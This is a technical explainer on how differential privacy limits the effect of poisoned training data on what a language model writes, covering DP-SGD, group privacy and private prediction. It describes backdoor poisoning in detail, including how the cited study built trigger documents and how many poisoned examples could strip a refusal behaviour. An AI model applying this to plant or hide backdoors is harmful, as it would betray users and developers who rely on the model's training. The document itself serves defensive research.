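# Differential privacy as a limit on how far poisoned training data can change what a language model writes

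## Data poisoning and the differential privacy guarantee

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning system's training data to change what the trained system does. A computation on data is differentially private if the presence or absence of any one record can change the probabilities of the possible results only by a small, stated amount. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced this property in 2006 to protect people whose details are in databases such as hospital records. The limit also applies to a record that an attacker adds to a dataset. How useful the limit is for language models is an open question, because an attacker can often plant many records and may want behaviour that a model trained on clean data almost never shows.

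### Triggers and planted replies

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Attackers can tamper with the web text by publishing or editing pages. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route much less. A poisoned example is any training example that an attacker has added, removed or altered.

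Some poisoning simply makes a model worse overall, while a backdoor uses training data to plant a specific behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because the attacker needs corrupted data during training and the trigger at test time.

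The experiments of Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give a concrete case. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. To make one poisoned document, the researchers took the opening of an ordinary text, up to 1,000 characters long, appended the trigger, and then appended 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Anthropic, which took part in the work, shows one that starts with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate and breaks off into multilingual nonsense. It also shows the result. Given the start of a research paper, a fully trained model with 13 billion parameters continued fluently about immunosuppressant doses for patients with organ damage. Given the same text with the trigger at the end, it produced random words and symbols. (Such documents worked in small numbers: 250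 sufficed at every model size the team tried.)

Gibberish comes in degrees, so the team measured it by perplexity, a score that rises as the tokens of a text become less predictable. In a second experiment, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, which can simply be counted. Souly and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. They also measured how often the model stayed in English with no trigger, and separately how often it did so when the prompt held a similar-looking but different string. Right after poisoning, the attack success rate was close to 100%, and the other two scores did not suffer. Such backdoors are hard to find by testing because a tester who does not know the trigger will almost never type it, and the model looks normal on every other prompt. A limit that follows from the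 training procedure does not depend on anyone guessing the trigger.

### The definition

Suppose a training procedure M runs on a dataset D. The procedure chooses examples at random for each step and may add random noise, so M(D) is a probability distribution over trained models. Differential privacy compares M(D) with M(D′), where D′ is a neighbouring dataset.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. The choice of privacy unit determines what counts as a record, which may be a token sequence, a document, or everything one user wrote. The meaning of "differ" also depends on the convention chosen. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) uses the most common one, under which one dataset is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. Under the replace-one convention, the datasets are the same size but one record has different contents. The zero-out convention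 replaces a real record with an empty one, which keeps the dataset size fixed while the empty record contributes nothing to training, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains.

These conventions matter when comparing published values of ε. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. It treats add-or-remove and zero-out guarantees as comparable. The difference matters for poisoning because an attacker who publishes a new page adds a record, while one who edits an existing page replaces a record. An ε calculated for additions and removals does not directly bound the effect of the edit.

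With neighbours fixed, the definition is one line. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

For any set of trained models, such as all those that give a wrong dose for a certain drug, the probability that training on D produces a model in that set is at most exp(ε) times the probability that training on D′ does, plus δ. Here D and D′ differ in one example. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, and changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). When δ is above zero, it is called approximate differential privacy, and the probability can exceed that limit by a small amount, at most δ.

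With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, the factor exp(ε) is about 7.39. If the procedure yields a wrong-dose model 1% of the time without a certain document, it does so at most 7.39% of the time with that document. The guarantee applies in both directions, so the document also cannot lower the 1% below about 0.14%. At ε = 0.1 the upper limit would be 1.11%. At ε = 0 the distribution of trained models is the same for every dataset, so the procedure learns nothing from the data. Useful training therefore needs an ε above zero, and how far above depends as much on convention as on principle. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning.

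Even a small δ can allow a serious privacy failure. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full from a dataset of a million would satisfy the definition with δ at about one in a million. For this reason, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish catastrophic failure, in which part of the data leaks outright, from graceful failure, in which the limit at ε breaks but a looser one, say at 2ε, still holds. The noise used to train neural networks fails gracefully.

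### One step of private training

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training text. Each example has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The longer the gradient, the more the example can change the parameters. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and repeats.

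DP-SGD, the training method developed by Abadi and colleagues, limits the influence of each example at every step. They rejected adding noise only to the finished parameters because no one can tightly characterize how much a deep network's final parameters depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

A step begins with sampling. Each example enters the batch independently, with the same small probability. The procedure then computes the gradient of every example in the batch separately and clips it: if its length exceeds a fixed threshold C, the procedure scales it down to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone. With C = 1, three gradients of lengths 0.4, 0.9 and 50 come out with lengths 0.4, 0.9 and 1. Without clipping, the third example would have decided the direction of the step almost alone. (Ordinary training often clips as well, but after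 averaging, which caps the size of the step and leaves one extreme example free to dominate it.)

Next, the procedure sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. Since no single example can contribute a vector longer than C, noise on this scale obscures whether any particular example was included. Finally, the procedure divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the result.

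*VaultGemma* (2025), a report from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with this procedure from the start of pretraining. The team ran 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. Noise is added once per batch, so the team used a very large batch to keep the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients, which improves the model's quality. Even so, the model performs about as well on standard benchmarks as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

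### From many steps to one ε and one δ

Each step uses the data again, so each leaks a little more information about it. Composition theory describes how these leaks add up. Its simplest result is that the ε values of purely differentially private computations add. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves this for independent computations. The probability of a particular sequence of results is the product of the separate probabilities, and switching to a neighbouring dataset changes each of these by at most a factor of exp(ε), where ε is that computation's own value. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so ten computations at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1.

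Simply adding up the privacy losses of a hundred thousand training steps gives a far too pessimistic bound, because it assumes that every step leaks as much as it can and in the same direction. In Steinke's example with noisy numerical releases, the maximum leak occurs only if every noise sample is positive. With 20 releases, the chance of that is about one in a million. Allowing a small δ lets the analyst exclude such unlikely outcomes and prove a much smaller ε for the rest. Gaussian noise needs a δ in any case, because some outcomes exceed any fixed limit on the ratio of the two probabilities, though they become rarer as the limit rises. No choice of σ therefore gives DP-SGD a pure guarantee.

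*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a privacy accountant as a tool that tracks the cumulative loss of privacy over all training iterations. Abadi and colleagues built one for Gaussian noise with random batches, and their proof allows each step to depend on the results of earlier ones, as training steps do. In their worked example, the batch is 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is one in 100,000 and training lasts 10,000 steps. The best earlier general theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 for that run, while their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training is the same in both cases, so any calculated ε is a proven upper bound that a better proof can lower. Under their analysis, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training for four times as many steps about doubles it.

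Random batches account for much of VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. The ε limit applies to the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under the two datasets. For a single Gaussian release, Steinke gives the average privacy loss as 1/(2σ²) if the example's gradient has the full length C. With σ at 0.614, that is about 1.3. So an observer who saw one noisy sum, and knew that a given sequence had been drawn for that batch, could use up most of a budget of 2 in one step. But the training data held 13 trillion tokens, or some 13 billion sequences, and each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. A typical sequence took part in about four steps over the whole run, and the finished model contains no record of which four. Accounting for all the steps gives VaultGemma a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence,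 under the zero-out convention.

The total is reliable only to the extent that the code matches the accountant's assumptions. Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data into batches for efficiency but analysed independent sampling because it was easier. VaultGemma's team later built a close version of independent sampling into the data loader. The total also leaves out any use of the data that bypasses the noisy steps. Ponomareva and colleagues give two examples. Developers often fit the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to text beforehand, and they tune training settings through repeated trial runs.

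### Post-processing

Anything computed from the output of a differentially private procedure, without further use of the data, keeps the same ε and δ. If f is a function of the trained model, such as its score on an exam, then the models that score above 90 form a set. The inequality in the definition of differential privacy holds for every set of models, so it also holds for the probability that the score exceeds 90. If f uses randomness of its own, it is a random choice among fixed functions, and averaging over that choice preserves the inequality.

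The rule covers compressing a model, testing it, and training it further on unrelated data. If a developer pretrains a model privately and then fine-tunes it in the ordinary way, the limit still holds for every pretraining sequence but not for the new examples. Developers commonly do the reverse, following ordinary pretraining with private fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* criticises this on privacy grounds, because a model may already have memorised personal details before the private stage begins. An attacker can exploit the same gap, because a limit on the influence of fine-tuning examples does not apply to a poisoned web page that entered during pretraining.

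### Why hiding a record also restrains a poisoner

Differential privacy prevents an observer who sees the trained model from telling with any confidence whether one person's record was in the training data. If the record could make some outcome far more likely, that outcome would be evidence that the record was there, so hiding the record means limiting its effect on every outcome. This also limits a poisoner, who wants a record to have a large effect on one chosen outcome. The definition makes no assumption about who wrote the record, why, or how typical it is. The guarantee holds for every pair of neighbours, including the pair in which D contains the most damaging document an attacker could devise and D′ does not. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of the remaining records.

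Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a limit on poisoning attacks. Their attacker knows the full training set and the training algorithm, including the distribution of its noise, but not the noise values drawn. The attacker tries to minimise an attack loss, such as the squared distance between the trained parameters and the parameters they want the victim's model to have. If the attacker alters one item and the loss is never negative, pure differential privacy keeps the expected loss at or above exp(−ε) times its value on clean data. The expected loss is the integral, over all levels from zero up, of the probability that the loss exceeds each level. Differential privacy prevents each of those probabilities from falling below exp(−ε) times its value on clean data, so the same limit applies to the expected loss. At ε = 2, at least 13.5%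 of the original expected squared distance remains, whichever item the attacker alters. A similar bound holds for δ above zero if the loss has a maximum.

The theorem is appealing because it holds without a detector or a list of known attacks. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless claim only "a degree of resistance", and they cite work in which privacy helped the attacker. When many users send in data or model updates and a server aggregates them privately, manipulated contributions can pass unnoticed among the rest. The limit also applies to a single record. Group privacy extends it to several records, but the limit weakens with each record added.

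Even for a single record, a valid limit may be too loose to be useful. At ε = 10, the upper end of what is customary in deep learning, exp(ε) is about 22,000. If an outcome has a probability of 1% without the record (its clean probability), the upper limit with the record is 220, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The limit of exp(ε) times the clean probability becomes vacuous once the clean probability passes about 0.0045% at ε = 10, or about 13.5% at ε = 2. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome sometimes gives a slightly tighter limit. At ε = 2 and a clean probability of 20%, the direct formula gives 148%, but the probability of the opposite outcome cannot fall from 80% to below about 11%, so the attacker can raise the original outcome's probability to at most 89%. At ε = 10, the same method gives a limit of 99.996% for the outcome that started at 1%.

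## From a limit on trained models to a limit on generated text

The differential privacy guarantee applies to the distribution over trained models, but a user sees only one model's reply to a prompt. The guarantee also covers that reply, because the reply depends on the training data only through the model.

### The derivation

Let D be the poisoned dataset and D′ the clean one, which differ in one example. Training on D yields a random model θ. Given a prompt x, θ assigns a total probability θ(S | x) to any set S of texts, such as all replies that contain a given link. Before training, the chance that a reply to x will fall in S is P_D(S | x), the average of θ(S | x) over all the models that training on D can produce. The same average for the clean data, P_D′(S | x), is the clean baseline p.

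Now pick any number a between 0 and 1. The models for which θ(S | x) exceeds a form a set, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them: training on D produces one of them with probability at most exp(ε) times the probability under D′, plus δ. This holds for every a. Integrating over a from 0 to 1 turns the probabilities on both sides into averages, the same step by which Ma and colleagues bound an attacker's expected loss. The factor exp(ε) comes out in front, δ over an interval of length 1 remains δ, and the result is

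P_D(S | x) ≤ exp(ε) · P_D′(S | x) + δ.

Post-processing gives the same result without the integral, because the model writes its reply without going back to the training data. The inequality holds even if the model always chooses its most probable token, because the required randomness comes from training. Ma and colleagues contrast this with an earlier defence against attacks on a finished classifier, which also used differential privacy but worked only if the classifier gave randomized answers.

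With the parameters of Google's VaultGemma, ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, a link that appears in 0.3% of replies to a prompt after training on clean data can appear in at most 2.2% if one poisoned sequence is added to that data. The δ term is too small to affect this figure.

### Triggers, conversations and common behaviours

The inequality holds for every prompt and every set of texts, even those nobody specified in advance, so it covers prompts containing any trigger the attacker chooses. The baseline is what a cleanly trained model would have written in response to the same prompt.

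An attacker may also search for a trigger after release, trying thousands of prompts on the finished model and keeping the one that works best. That search is a computation on the model, so the inequality relates its chance of success to the chance that the same search succeeds against a model trained on clean data, which may be well above zero if the search is thorough.

S may contain texts of any length, and ε is the same for a one-word answer and a novel. A whole conversation also counts as a text, even if each question depends on the previous answer. *Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal version, in which a privately trained model answers any number of next-token queries under the ε from its training. The same ε covers all the replies that all its users ever receive. Suppose models trained on clean data write a certain link once in ten million replies,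 and users request a million replies. The expected number of replies with the link is then 0.1, and one poisoned example can raise it to at most 0.74 at ε = 2. If every clean model has the same rate, the chance that at least one user sees the link is about 9.5%, and the poisoned example can raise it to at most about 70%.

All this assumes that the poisoned example does not enter the conversation some other way. If the attacker's page is still on the web, a model with a search tool may fetch it in the middle of a reply. The training guarantee does not limit the page's effect on what the model writes next.

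Like the guarantee it comes from, the bound on text limits how far a behaviour's probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. One poisoned example therefore cannot remove a safety behaviour that clean training produces almost always. Suppose a cleanly trained model refuses a certain dangerous request 95% of the time. At ε = 2, one poisoned example can raise the share of replies that do not refuse from 5% to at most 36.9%, so the model still refuses more than 63% of the time. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, the minimum refusal rate is 92.6%. For a behaviour that appears in half of clean replies, the minimum is 6.8%.

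### One bad run in a thousand

The probability in the text bound averages over the random batches and noise of training and over the random draw of the reply. The bound holds separately for each attacker, prompt and dataset. The average over training can hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose that, on poisoned data, one training run in a thousand yields a model that writes the planted link on every triggered prompt, while the other 999 yield models that never write it. The probability of the link is then 0.1%. If the clean baseline were 0.02%, the bound at ε = 2 would be 0.148%, so this case would satisfy it. But a company that ships the one bad model has a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%, for every user and for as long as the model stays in service.

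The original guarantee mostly covers this case, because it applies to any set of models, including the set of backdoored ones. If poisoned training produces a backdoored model with probability 0.1%, clean training must do so with probability at least 0.0135%. About one clean run in 7,400 would then have to end with the same backdoor although no attacker had planted it, which is hard to believe for an arbitrary trigger. If clean training essentially never produces such a model, training with one poisoned example does so with probability at most δ, which for VaultGemma is about one run in nine billion.

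The bound on text is weaker than the bound on models from which it follows. For example, two clean training procedures could both have a baseline of 0.02% for the link. Under the first, every model writes the link in 0.02% of its replies. Under the second, one run in 5,000 produces a model that always writes it, and the other runs produce models that never do. The text bound allows 0.148% in both cases, but the bound on models distinguishes them. With the second procedure, a poisoned example could raise the share of bad runs to about one in 677. With the first, clean training never produces a model that writes the link in more than 0.02% of replies, so poisoned training produces one with probability at most δ, and the attacker achieves practically nothing. Leaving δ aside, one changed example can make a kind of model more or less common by a factor of at most exp(ε), but it cannot produce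 a kind of model that clean training never produces.

The text bound alone shows that if the link appears in at most 0.148% of replies on average across training runs, it can appear in half or more of the replies in at most about 0.3% of runs. The developer cannot tell from any of these figures whether a particular trained model has the backdoor, because they are probabilities for the training procedure before it runs. If the model does have the backdoor, the harm falls on all its users.

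The odds also depend on the attacker not knowing which noise the training run will draw, as Ma and colleagues assume. Once the batches and noise are fixed, training is deterministic, so an attacker who knew them in advance could look for a document that works against that exact noise. To limit poisoning, the developer must therefore keep the random seed secret until nobody can alter the data. A leak after training would damage the privacy of the people in the data but come too late to help the poisoner.

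### One exact string or a kind of reply

The bound is very low for an exact string. If a model gives each token of a 50-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying by exp(2) gives less than 10⁻¹⁴, and VaultGemma's δ is more than ten thousand times larger. The bound is therefore almost equal to δ, so one poisoned sequence can raise the probability of that exact reply to at most about one in nine billion.

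Attackers rarely need exact wording. They want any reply that recommends the wrong dose or contains the link, and the probability of such a set of replies is the sum over an enormous number of strings. When δ is above zero, it therefore matters that the definition applies to sets and not just to single outcomes. A backdoor could pick at random among a trillion phrasings of the same bad advice. Each phrasing would have a probability of 10⁻¹², which is below VaultGemma's δ, so checking each string separately would find nothing wrong, even if clean models never wrote any of them and the backdoored model wrote nothing else. The definition rules this out because it adds δ only once for the whole set. If clean models never give the advice, the total probability of the advice is at most δ. (Under pure differential privacy the problem does not arise, since adding up the inequalities for the single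 strings gives the inequality for the set.) The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted works this way, as its replies are random tokens and practically never repeat.

How useful the bound is depends on the choice of S, the set of outputs it is applied to. Suppose 5% of clean replies to a shopping question mention a certain brand. At ε = 2, one poisoned example could raise that to as much as 37%. If S contains only replies that link to one particular page on the brand's site, which clean models might write once in a million replies, the limit is about seven in a million. The bound therefore leaves more room for an attacker who only wants the brand mentioned.

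The bound limits the difference between two training procedures, so no choice of S makes it a ban on particular words. If a false claim is already common in the clean data, models trained on that data may repeat it often, and a small ε means only that they would repeat it about as often if any one example were removed. To block a string outright, a developer needs another tool, such as an output filter.

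### Private prediction

Developers who sell access to a model without releasing its weights can use private prediction instead of private training. They train the model without noise and apply differential privacy to each token as the system generates it. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) argue in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* that DP-SGD guards against an adversary who holds the weights, while the users of most commercial services see only text.

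PMixED splits the private data into 80 separate parts and fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each. For every new token, it selects each of the 80 models with probability 3%. It mixes each selected model's next-token probabilities with those of the public model, giving the selected model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a set distance of the public model's probabilities. It then samples the token from the average of these mixtures. For about 9% of tokens at these settings, it selects no model and samples from the public model alone. Removing one part of the data removes only one of the 80 models, so the average changes little.

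Here, privacy loss continues to grow after training because generating each token queries the private models again. Flemings and colleagues measure the loss with Rényi differential privacy, a variant in which the losses from successive releases add up, and they give each token an equal share of the total. In their main experiment, the total corresponds to ε = 8 with δ at one in 100,000 and covers 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. On text from Wikipedia, the public model had a perplexity of 38.6, an ordinary fine-tuned model 25.1 and PMixED 32.0, about one point better than DP-SGD at the same ε. Spreading the same total over 8,192 tokens worsened PMixED's perplexity by 1.6 points. The team calls the limit on queries perhaps PMixED's biggest limitation.

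A formula from Google researchers shows how the total grows when each token costs a fixed amount. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, prompt a model with batches of private examples and average the model's token scores over the batch. Every token that draws on a batch adds the same small amount to a running sum ρ for that batch, and the guarantee is

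ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ)).

Suppose each such token adds 0.001, with δ again at one in 100,000. Then ε is about 2.2 after 100 tokens, 7.8 after 1,000, and 31.5 after 10,000, which is too large to give a useful limit for almost any behaviour. At first ε grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and later in proportion to it. A privately trained model has the same ε however many tokens it generates. The batches in this scheme share no examples, so each has its own budget. This let the team generate thousands of synthetic examples, where earlier methods managed fewer than ten.

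SubMix, a system by Ginart and colleagues, uses more of its privacy budget on some queries than on others. It divides the users' data into parts, splits each part in half and fine-tunes a model on each half. If the two models give similar probabilities for the next token, neither has memorised anything special there, and SubMix can rely on them heavily. If the probabilities differ, it relies more on the public model. It deducts each token's privacy loss from a budget for each part, and once any budget runs out, it issues a stop signal and uses only the public model. At 1,024 queries and ε = 2, SubMix reached a perplexity of 26.9, against 37.5 for the public model and 20.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, that ε is on the Rényi scale and rests on a relaxed notion of privacy that the team devised. The standard conversion they quote would make it about 13.5 at a δ of one in 100,000, so it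 isn't directly comparable with VaultGemma's 2.

Later systems try to use less of the privacy budget per token. Amin and colleagues take a token from a public prompt whenever the public and private distributions nearly agree, so that only the check uses privacy budget. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of tokens then have to be private. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) extends PMixED to use the public model in the opposite case, when the two distributions differ too much and a private answer would use a lot of the budget. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) clips only the part of the token scores that differs from the public scores, and reports at least an eightfold reduction in computation for private text of the same quality.

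Even so, these methods lose accuracy when one privacy budget must cover many tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, reimplemented PMixED with a total ε of about 1. It kept at most 56% of the accuracy gain from private data when the budget covered 100 tokens, and between 1% and 3% when it covered a million. At a million tokens, it answered at least 85% of queries from the public model alone. The exact percentages may understate PMixED's performance, because they were comparing it with their own method and used only 2,048 articles and at most 32 private models, fewer than PMixED's designers used. The decline itself follows from dividing a fixed budget among more tokens.

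If one of PMixED's 80 models has learned a backdoor perfectly, its weight in each token is about 1.1%, averaged over the random selection, and less after mixing. To produce a planted 20-token reply that the other models consider improbable, sampling would have to follow the backdoored model repeatedly. The privacy unit also helps the defender, because a whole part of the data counts as one record. Ten poisoned examples in the same part therefore weaken the guarantee no more than one does, whereas under example-level private training each additional example multiplies the limit again. Attackers can try to spread their examples over many parts, however.

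The guarantee has two gaps. Once the privacy budget runs out, the service has to stop, switch to the public model or continue without a guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public model, so a backdoor from its pretraining data can affect any answer that relies on that model, including the system's most cautious answers.

Measurements of private prediction also provide some evidence of the link between privacy and poisoning. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) tested four private prediction algorithms, most of them built for classification, against adversaries who could poison the data and send queries. The algorithms that were easier to poison leaked much more information, and adversaries who could not choose the queries learned much less. A backdoor attacker typically chooses both the poisoned data and the triggered prompt.

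Some systems for private generation give a different kind of guarantee, which can hide whether a planted string was in the training data without keeping it out of the output. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use PAC privacy, which limits how much an observer can infer about a secret drawn from a known distribution. They form 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tune a small add-on to GPT-2 on each subset. One subset is chosen at random as the real one, and its identity is the secret. At each token all 128 models vote, and the system adds noise according to how much they disagree. In one test the researchers forced the 64 models whose subsets held a planted string to vote for it every time. Without noise, an observer could tell almost perfectly whether the real subset held the string. With enough noise, the observer could do no better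 than chance, but the system still produced the planted token about half the time, whether or not the real subset held the string.

That result is consistent with their guarantee, because the string was in the private text under both hypotheses. A poisoner cares about the difference between a corpus with the string and one without it. When the researchers only trained on the planted strings, repeating them up to 64 times, no model voted for them, so without the forcing the token would not have appeared. If adding one record made the token go from never appearing to appearing half the time, that would violate differential privacy at any ε unless δ were about one half.

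## How the limit weakens as more examples are altered

Anyone who can publish one web page can usually publish more, and Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with 250 documents. A differential privacy guarantee for one altered example implies a guarantee for k altered examples, called group privacy. Group privacy needs no further assumption about the training procedure, but its limit rises very quickly with k.

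### Changing one example at a time

Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ the poisoned one, which differ in k examples. A chain of datasets connects them: D₁ contains the first poisoned example and is otherwise clean, D₂ contains the first two, and so on. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next. Write pᵢ for the probability of a behaviour after training on Dᵢ. Pure differential privacy gives p₁ ≤ exp(ε) · p₀, then p₂ ≤ exp(ε) · p₁ ≤ exp(2ε) · p₀, and after k steps

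p′ ≤ exp(kε) · p,

where p is the clean baseline p₀ and p′ is the probability after poisoning, pₖ.

The intermediate datasets exist only in the proof, so nobody has to train on them. The limit also holds when an attacker designs the k examples to work together, because the guarantee for each step does not depend on the other records. At ε = 0.5, ten poisoned examples can multiply the probability of a behaviour by at most about 148, and twenty by at most about 22,000.

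Here k counts the steps between neighbouring datasets. Under the add-or-remove convention, adding ten pages takes ten steps, but editing ten pages takes twenty, because each edit counts as a removal and an addition. At ε = 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 148 for the added pages and about 22,000 for the edited ones.

For pure differential privacy in general, the factor exp(kε) cannot be lowered, because some procedures reach it. For example, a procedure could publish the number of records of some kind, plus noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of exp(ε) for every unit of distance from zero. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the procedure satisfies pure differential privacy at ε. If ε = 0.5, the number published from clean data has a 0.34% chance of being at least ten above the true count. If an attacker adds ten records of that kind, the chance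 of reaching that same threshold is 50%, which is exactly exp(5) times as high.

An older use of group privacy is to limit collusion. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar considered procedures such as auctions, whose participants may lie about their preferences to get a better result. If the procedure is differentially private, one participant's report has little effect on the outcome, so there is little to gain by lying. For k participants who lie together, ε becomes kε. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) restates the definition of differential privacy as a limit on how much one person's report can change anyone's expected benefit. With ε = 0.01, a group of ten can raise its expected benefit by at most about 10.5%. That limit is useful because kε is far below 1. A poisoner usually wants to multiply a small probability by thousands, which requires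 kε to be about 7 or more.

### The smallest number of poisoned examples

Ma and colleagues apply the chain argument to their attack loss, which the attacker tries to minimise. If the loss is never negative, altering k items cannot reduce its expected value below exp(−kε) times its value on clean data. If the loss is never positive, its negative is the attacker's gain, and altering k items can multiply the expected gain by at most exp(kε). The probability of a behaviour in generated text is a gain of this kind, so k poisoned examples can multiply it by at most exp(kε).

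They then solve for k. To change the expected loss by a factor of τ, an attacker has to alter at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

items. Suppose a behaviour appears in one reply in a million after clean training. At ε = 0.5, an attacker needs at least 19 poisoned examples to raise it to 1%, and at least 27 to raise it to one half. Because of the logarithm, a behaviour that is ten times rarer costs the attacker only 2.3/ε more examples. This is about five at ε = 0.5 and about one at ε = 2. Halving ε, on the other hand, doubles the minimum for every target.

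The theorem gives a number of altered examples below which an attack must fail, but it does not guarantee that an attack with that many will succeed. Ma and colleagues' own attacks fell short of their limit. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, list this result first among the poisoning defences that start from a differentially private learner.

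### How δ accumulates

Private training of neural networks has a δ above zero, and the chain multiplies δ as well. After one step, p₁ ≤ exp(ε) · p + δ. The second step multiplies all of that by exp(ε) and adds another δ, so p₂ ≤ exp(2ε) · p + δ · (1 + exp(ε)). By the k-th step the first δ has grown by a factor of exp((k − 1)ε), while the last has not grown at all. Summing the series gives

p′ ≤ exp(kε) · p + δ · (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1).

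Ma and colleagues prove the same inequality for any attack loss whose size is bounded. A common textbook version, due to Salil Vadhan, replaces the second term with k · exp(kε) · δ, which is simpler and still valid but larger. At ε = 0.5 and k = 10, it multiplies δ by 1,484, while the exact sum multiplies it by 227.

The following table applies the inequality to a procedure with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸ and a behaviour with a clean baseline of one in a million.

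| Poisoned examples (k) | exp(kε) · p | δ term | Limit on p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000016 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000017 |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.0000023 | 0.00015 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.00034 | 0.022 |
| 27 | 0.73 | 0.011 | 0.74 |
| 28 | 1.20 | 0.019 | vacuous |
| 35 | 39.8 | 0.61 | vacuous |
| 36 | 65.7 | 1.01 | vacuous |

With 20 poisoned examples, the planted behaviour can appear in at most 2.2% of replies. Each further example multiplies this limit by 1.65, so with 28 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. With 36, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the formula gives no useful limit even for a behaviour that clean training never produces. Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, only raises the number of examples at which this happens from 36 to 46.

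The same number applies in the opposite direction, when poisoning aims to remove a behaviour. Under pure differential privacy, no number of poisoned examples can reduce a positive expected loss to zero. With δ above zero, Ma and colleagues' theorem no longer rules this out once k is large enough. For a behaviour that clean training always produces, such as a refusal, their formula at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸ allows complete removal from k = 36 onwards.

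### Why the chain is too pessimistic

The chain holds for every procedure that satisfies the stated ε and δ, so it does not use any other information about the noise in DP-SGD. It also allows the probability of the behaviour to grow by the full factor exp(ε) at every step, however common the behaviour has already become.

The limit can be tightened slightly without any further information. At each step, the inequality can also be applied to the opposite outcome, as for a single record, and the lower of the two limits used. In the example above, the limit follows the table up to k = 26, where p′ is at most 45%. After that, each additional altered example can reduce the share of replies without the planted behaviour by a factor of at most 1.65. At k = 28 the attack success rate can therefore be at most about 80%, whereas the simple formula gives a limit above 100%. At k = 36 the limit is 99.6%,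 which is of little use to a defender.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) offers much larger gains by describing privacy as a statistical test. Suppose an observer sees one reply and guesses that the training data contained the poisoned example whenever the reply contains the planted behaviour. This guess is wrong with probability p if the data were clean and right with probability p′ if they were poisoned. Any limit on how well observers can perform such tests therefore limits p′ for each p. The paper calls the full curve of these limits a trade-off function and shows that it contains the same information as the complete list of (ε, δ) pairs that the procedure satisfies. A single pair gives one line touching that curve, so its limit is close to the curve at one value of p and loose elsewhere.

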